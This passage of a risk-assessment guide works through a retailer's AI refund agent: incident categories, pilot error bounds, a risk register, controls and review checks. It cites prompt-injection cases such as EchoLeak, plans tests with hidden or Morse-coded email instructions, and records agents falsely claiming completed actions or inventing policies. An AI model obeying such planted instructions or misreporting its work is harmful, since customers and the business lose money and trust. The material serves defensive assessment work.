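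| Technical security | Meta promised to fix its check of email addresses before relaunching | Checks of identity and eligibility inside the refund software |
| Operations | Meta began to review its other account recovery tools | A named person to investigate each failure and look for the same fault elsewhere |
| Transparency | Meta notified regulators and users | A draft notice to customers, and an easy way to reach a person |
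| Financial remedies | The BMW dealership honoured its chatbot's offer | A budget and a rule for honouring mistaken promises |
| Legal action | A tribunal made Air Canada pay | Saved conversations, which either side might need as evidence |
| Denial | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | Nothing, since denial protects no customer |

The categories overlap. Popchanovska and colleagues count a court-ordered payment as both a legal action and a financial remedy. When two people labelled the same 300 records, they chose identical sets of labels for only 81. That matters little here, because the retailer needs a list of ideas, not a precise count.

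The classification also doesn't show which responses worked, so the retailer should test each control it adopts.

### What the pilot adds

The incident records don't include rates for any of these failures, so the retailer runs a pilot of 2,000 conversations. The agent drafts each answer and refund. Two employees check each draft before it reaches the customer, and they find no wrong refunds.

If the true rate of wrong refunds is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

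p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%.

The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.15%. At 20,000 conversations a month, that means at most about 30 wrong refunds on average. If each cost the full $200, the loss would be $6,000 a month, or $72,000 a year. At the average refund of $45, it would be $1,350 a month.

These are upper limits and not predictions, so the real loss could be close to zero. The limit would rise quickly if the pilot had found some errors:

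| Wrong refunds in the pilot | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit per month | Monthly cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 30 | $6,000 |
| 1 | 0.24% | 47 | $9,400 |
| 2 | 0.31% | 63 | $12,600 |
| 5 | 0.53% | 105 | $21,000 |

#### Why the true limit may be higher

Only about 200 of the 2,000 conversations involved a refund, so the upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5% of refunds. Calculating the limit per refund makes no difference in a normal month, but after Christmas the number of refunds might triple to 6,000. The limit would then be 90 wrong refunds, or $18,000, even if the total number of conversations stayed the same.

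The conversations may also not be independent. They could, for example, have come from 400 customers who each wrote five times about similar problems. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per customer and ρ measures how alike each customer's conversations are. If m is 5 and ρ is 0.5, the 2,000 conversations provide only as much information as about 667 independent ones, and the limit rises from 30 wrong refunds a month to about 90.

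The employees could miss errors too, especially after approving hundreds of good drafts in a row. The retailer can measure this by adding 20 deliberately wrong refunds to the queue. If the employees catch 16 of them (80%), the limit rises to 0.15%/0.8, or about 0.19%, which is 37 or 38 wrong refunds a month.

#### Why the pilot can't measure fraud

The customers in the pilot were mostly honest and didn't know what the agent could do. If someone later posts a working trick online, the number of attempts could go from zero to hundreds overnight, a rate that can't be estimated from any pilot.

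The retailer can limit the loss instead. Its normal refunds come to about $3,000 a day, so it might stop automatic refunds at $5,000 a day. Fraudsters could then take about $2,000 a day without reaching the cap. If nobody noticed for seven weeks, roughly as long as the attack on Meta's tool lasted, they could take about $98,000. The retailer therefore also needs an alarm that goes off well below the cap, for example when refunds are 25% above normal for two days in a row.

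### The risk register

In the pilot, the agent also made eight wrong statements about policy and twice falsely claimed to have done something. The register below converts these counts into 95% ranges at full volume. All the monthly figures are invented.

| Failure | Supporting records | Evidence that it can happen | Times a month | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States a wrong policy or price | Air Canada; Cursor; Who Gives A Crap; BMW Toronto | Strong: a tribunal ruling and a company's admission | 35–158 | Usually small, but one promise could cost far more than $200 |
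| 2. Refunds a customer who isn't eligible | None directly; BMW Toronto is closest | Weak | 0–30 | Up to $200 each |
| 3. Follows a fraudster's hidden or encoded instructions | Grok-linked trading bot; Rufus; EchoLeak | Moderate: demonstrations and one reported loss | Unknown | About $2,000 a day under the cap |
| 4. Lets someone into another customer's account | Meta; LlamaIndex | Strong: Meta's own notice to a regulator | Unknown | High: could affect thousands of customers |
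| 5. Claims to have done something it hasn't | PayPal; Facebook's invented ticket number | Weak: individual customers' reports | 2–72 | Usually small; worse if the customer misses a deadline |
| 6. Refunds a payment that the bank also reverses | None | Reasoning, supported by payment records | 5–20 | Up to $200 each, plus any bank fee |

Rows 3 and 4 are deliberately marked "unknown" because "low" would be a guess, and a manager might later treat it as a finding. In the EchoLeak case, a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft's assistant reveal data. This case is especially relevant because the retailer's agent also reads emails from strangers.

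Each failure also needs a control, a test and an owner:

| Failure | Control | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent links to the policy it relies on and can't create discounts | Ask 200 policy questions, including 20 on which documents disagree | Customer service manager |
| 2 | The refund software checks the order, date and amount itself | Check a random 1,000 conversations a month | Payments manager |
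| 3 | An email alone can't trigger a refund; the customer must confirm it after logging in | Send 100 emails with hidden, Morse-coded or number-coded instructions | Security lead |
| 4 | The software opens only the orders of the customer who is logged in | Try to open another test customer's order, both through the agent and directly | Security lead |
| 5 | The payment system sends the confirmation, not the agent | Compare 200 confirmations with the payment log | Payments manager |
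| 6 | The software refuses a refund while a bank dispute is open | Try to refund ten test orders with open disputes | Payments manager |

Most of these controls are in the ordinary software around the model, since an agent may ignore its instructions. The agent's payment credentials should also allow only refunds, unlike the broad token that PocketOS's coding agent used.

The retailer could reasonably launch after the tests for rows 3 and 4 succeed. Lowering the automatic limit from $200 to $50 for the first three months would be sensible. Since the average refund is $45, the lower limit should still cover most requests, and it would cut the maximum cost of wrong refunds from $6,000 to $1,500 a month. But staff would have to spend time approving the larger refunds.

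### Claims the evidence supports

The assessor could defend these three statements:

- "Customer-service agents have told customers about prices and policies that did not exist, and at least one company had to pay for it." The Air Canada ruling is enough to establish this.
- "If conditions stay as they were in the pilot, we are 95% confident that wrong refunds will average no more than about 30 a month." The condition at the start is essential.
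- "The refund limit does not cap what a mistaken promise could cost us." The BMW case supports this, although another retailer might have refused to honour the offer.

Three similar statements go too far:

- "Wrong answers are the main danger, because four of our six incidents involve them." Wrong answers are easy for customers to screenshot and for journalists to explain. The proportion of records doesn't establish how common or harmful they are.
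- "Customers are unlikely to trick the agent, because nobody did so in the pilot." The pilot included few people with any reason to try.
- "The agent makes fewer mistakes than our staff." This may well be true, but the retailer never measured its staff on the same conversations. It could do so cheaply by having the same two employees check 2,000 human replies.

### When to reopen the assessment

The assessment describes one version of the agent with one set of permissions. Any of the following should reopen at least part of it.

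Raising the refund limit to $500 would increase the maximum cost of 30 wrong refunds from $6,000 to $15,000 and make fraud more attractive. Letting the agent change delivery addresses would create a new way to steal goods, so it would need its own row in the register.

A new model can change how an agent behaves. In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket Woolworths reported that its assistant, Olive, had started talking about its "angry" mother. One was only trying to reschedule a delivery, according to CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*. This followed an upgrade to Google's Gemini, according to the title of the record in Atherton's list. Nobody was badly hurt, but the behaviour would have surprised anyone who had tested only the older version. The retailer in this assessment can replay its saved pilot conversations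 through a new model with the refund tool disconnected. Replaying won't catch everything, because customers would have replied differently to different answers, so a short live pilot should follow.

If a new advisory affects an installed version of a package, the security lead should update the package and rerun the tests for rows 3 and 4. If it affects a package the retailer doesn't use, a line in the log is enough.

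The assessor can save the searches and repeat them once a month. A case matters more if it involves a control that the retailer relies on. For example, if a fraudster gets past another company's login confirmation, the retailer should test its own the same week.

If 0.15% of conversations end in a wrong refund, a monthly check of 1,000 conversations should find 1.5 on average. It would find five or more only about 2% of the time, so five is a reasonable threshold for pausing refunds and investigating. The retailer should also review the register before Christmas, when refund requests increase.

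### Mistakes a reviewer can look for

A reviewer who knows nothing about AI can still find most of the common mistakes in an assessment like this one.

| Mistake | How to spot it |
|---|---|
| Treating a number of incidents as a likelihood | The likelihood column gives no number of conversations, users or tests |
| Counting one case twice | Two records involve the same company; ask whether they cite the same event |
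| Including flaws in software that the system doesn't use | The package or version isn't on the developers' list |
| Searching only for the same kind of product | Every incident involves a customer-service chatbot |
| Copying the databases' blind spots | Every row has a supporting record, so nobody looked for risks without one |
| Relying on the model to control itself | The control begins "the agent is told not to" |
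| Running a pilot on easy cases | Nobody can say how many conversations involved a refund or an attempted trick |
| Testing one system and launching another | The model version, instructions or permissions differ between the pilot and the launch plan |
| Treating a software severity score as the harm to customers | The severity column has a number out of 10 but no money, people or consequences |
| Hiding uncertainty | Every likelihood is a single figure, and none is unknown |

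A reviewer with only an hour could work through just the most serious row. For row 4, that means reading Meta's notice, checking which of the conditions behind the breach are present in the retailer's system, and watching someone try to open another customer's order. If the order opens, the retailer isn't ready to launch, whatever is written in the register.
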